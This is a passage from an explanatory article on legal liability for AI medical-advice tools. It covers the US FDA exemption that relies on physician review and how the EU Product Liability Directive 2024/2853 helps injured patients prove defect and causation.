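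For a language model, the "basis" in the fourth criterion has to mean the evidence that supports the advice, since nobody can yet show reliably what caused the model to give that advice. The AMA adopted a policy in June 2026 to help establish standards for attributing evidence in these tools. Even good evidence wouldn't alert a doctor to information the software left out, such as the discharge letter.

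Under the exemption, a developer can avoid FDA regulation because a doctor is able to check the advice. If a patient is injured, the developer can then argue that the doctor should have caught the error. If doctors miss most such errors, their review does little to protect patients, but it may still weaken an injured patient's claim against the developer.

The FDA could reduce this problem by asking developers who want the exemption to test whether doctors catch errors. A developer could show doctors realistic cases, some with planted errors, and report how many errors the doctors caught at their normal working speed. If they caught few, the tool would need either a better display or review as a device. This would cost far less than a trial of patient outcomes, and it would test the assumption behind the exemption. It would not help with systems that eventually act before any physician reviews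 their output, as in Utah's pilots.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will soon give patients in the European Union another route to compensation. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products on sale before then stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones.

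The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or over the internet. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

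The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
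- **Presumed cause.** If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The man who bled could obtain the log through disclosure and argue that a dosing tool is defective if it doesn't use the latest result. If the court agreed, it could presume causation, because bleeding is typical of too much enoxaparin. The company would then have to show that he would have bled anyway. Under the more-likely-than-not test, he would have had to prove causation himself, and an increase in risk from 2% to 3% would probably have defeated his claim.

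The developer would also lose the defence that worked in Alabama. A contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, and a doctor's mistake doesn't reduce it, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. If the developer controls the updates, it remains liable after the sale for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

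A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence would be hard to use for hallucinations or outdated inputs, because researchers have documented these problems for years.

Logs could still be missing by the time a patient sues. A patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the EU's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A company can't disclose a log it has lawfully deleted, so the patient might have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

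### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Privacy breaches and discrimination aren't enough on their own. If a tool wrongly ranks a woman as low priority for screening and she suffers no illness as a result, she would have to claim under another law.

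It also doesn't apply to medical care, which is a service. A claim that the doctor should have checked the creatinine remains a negligence claim under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Free and open-source software is excluded if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a model released this way into a commercial dosing tool can still be liable for the tool, so an injured patient would usually have someone to sue. The patient might have no one to sue if a hospital downloaded a free model and set it up itself, unless the hospital changed the model substantially enough to become a manufacturer.

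The directive is less clear about information. Its introductory text states that information is not a product, so a publisher isn't liable under the directive for the contents of an e-book. A developer might argue that a model's wrong advice is also information. The patient could reply that the defect is in the software that generated the advice, just as a faulty dose calculator is defective even though its output is only a number. The patient's argument seems stronger for a tool sold to recommend treatment, but courts will have to decide how far it extends to a general chatbot.

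The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it doesn't cover most harm from bad legal advice. If drafting software invented a case and Ms Ortega lost her claim against the landlord because of it, she would have to rely on contract law or a negligence claim against her lawyer.
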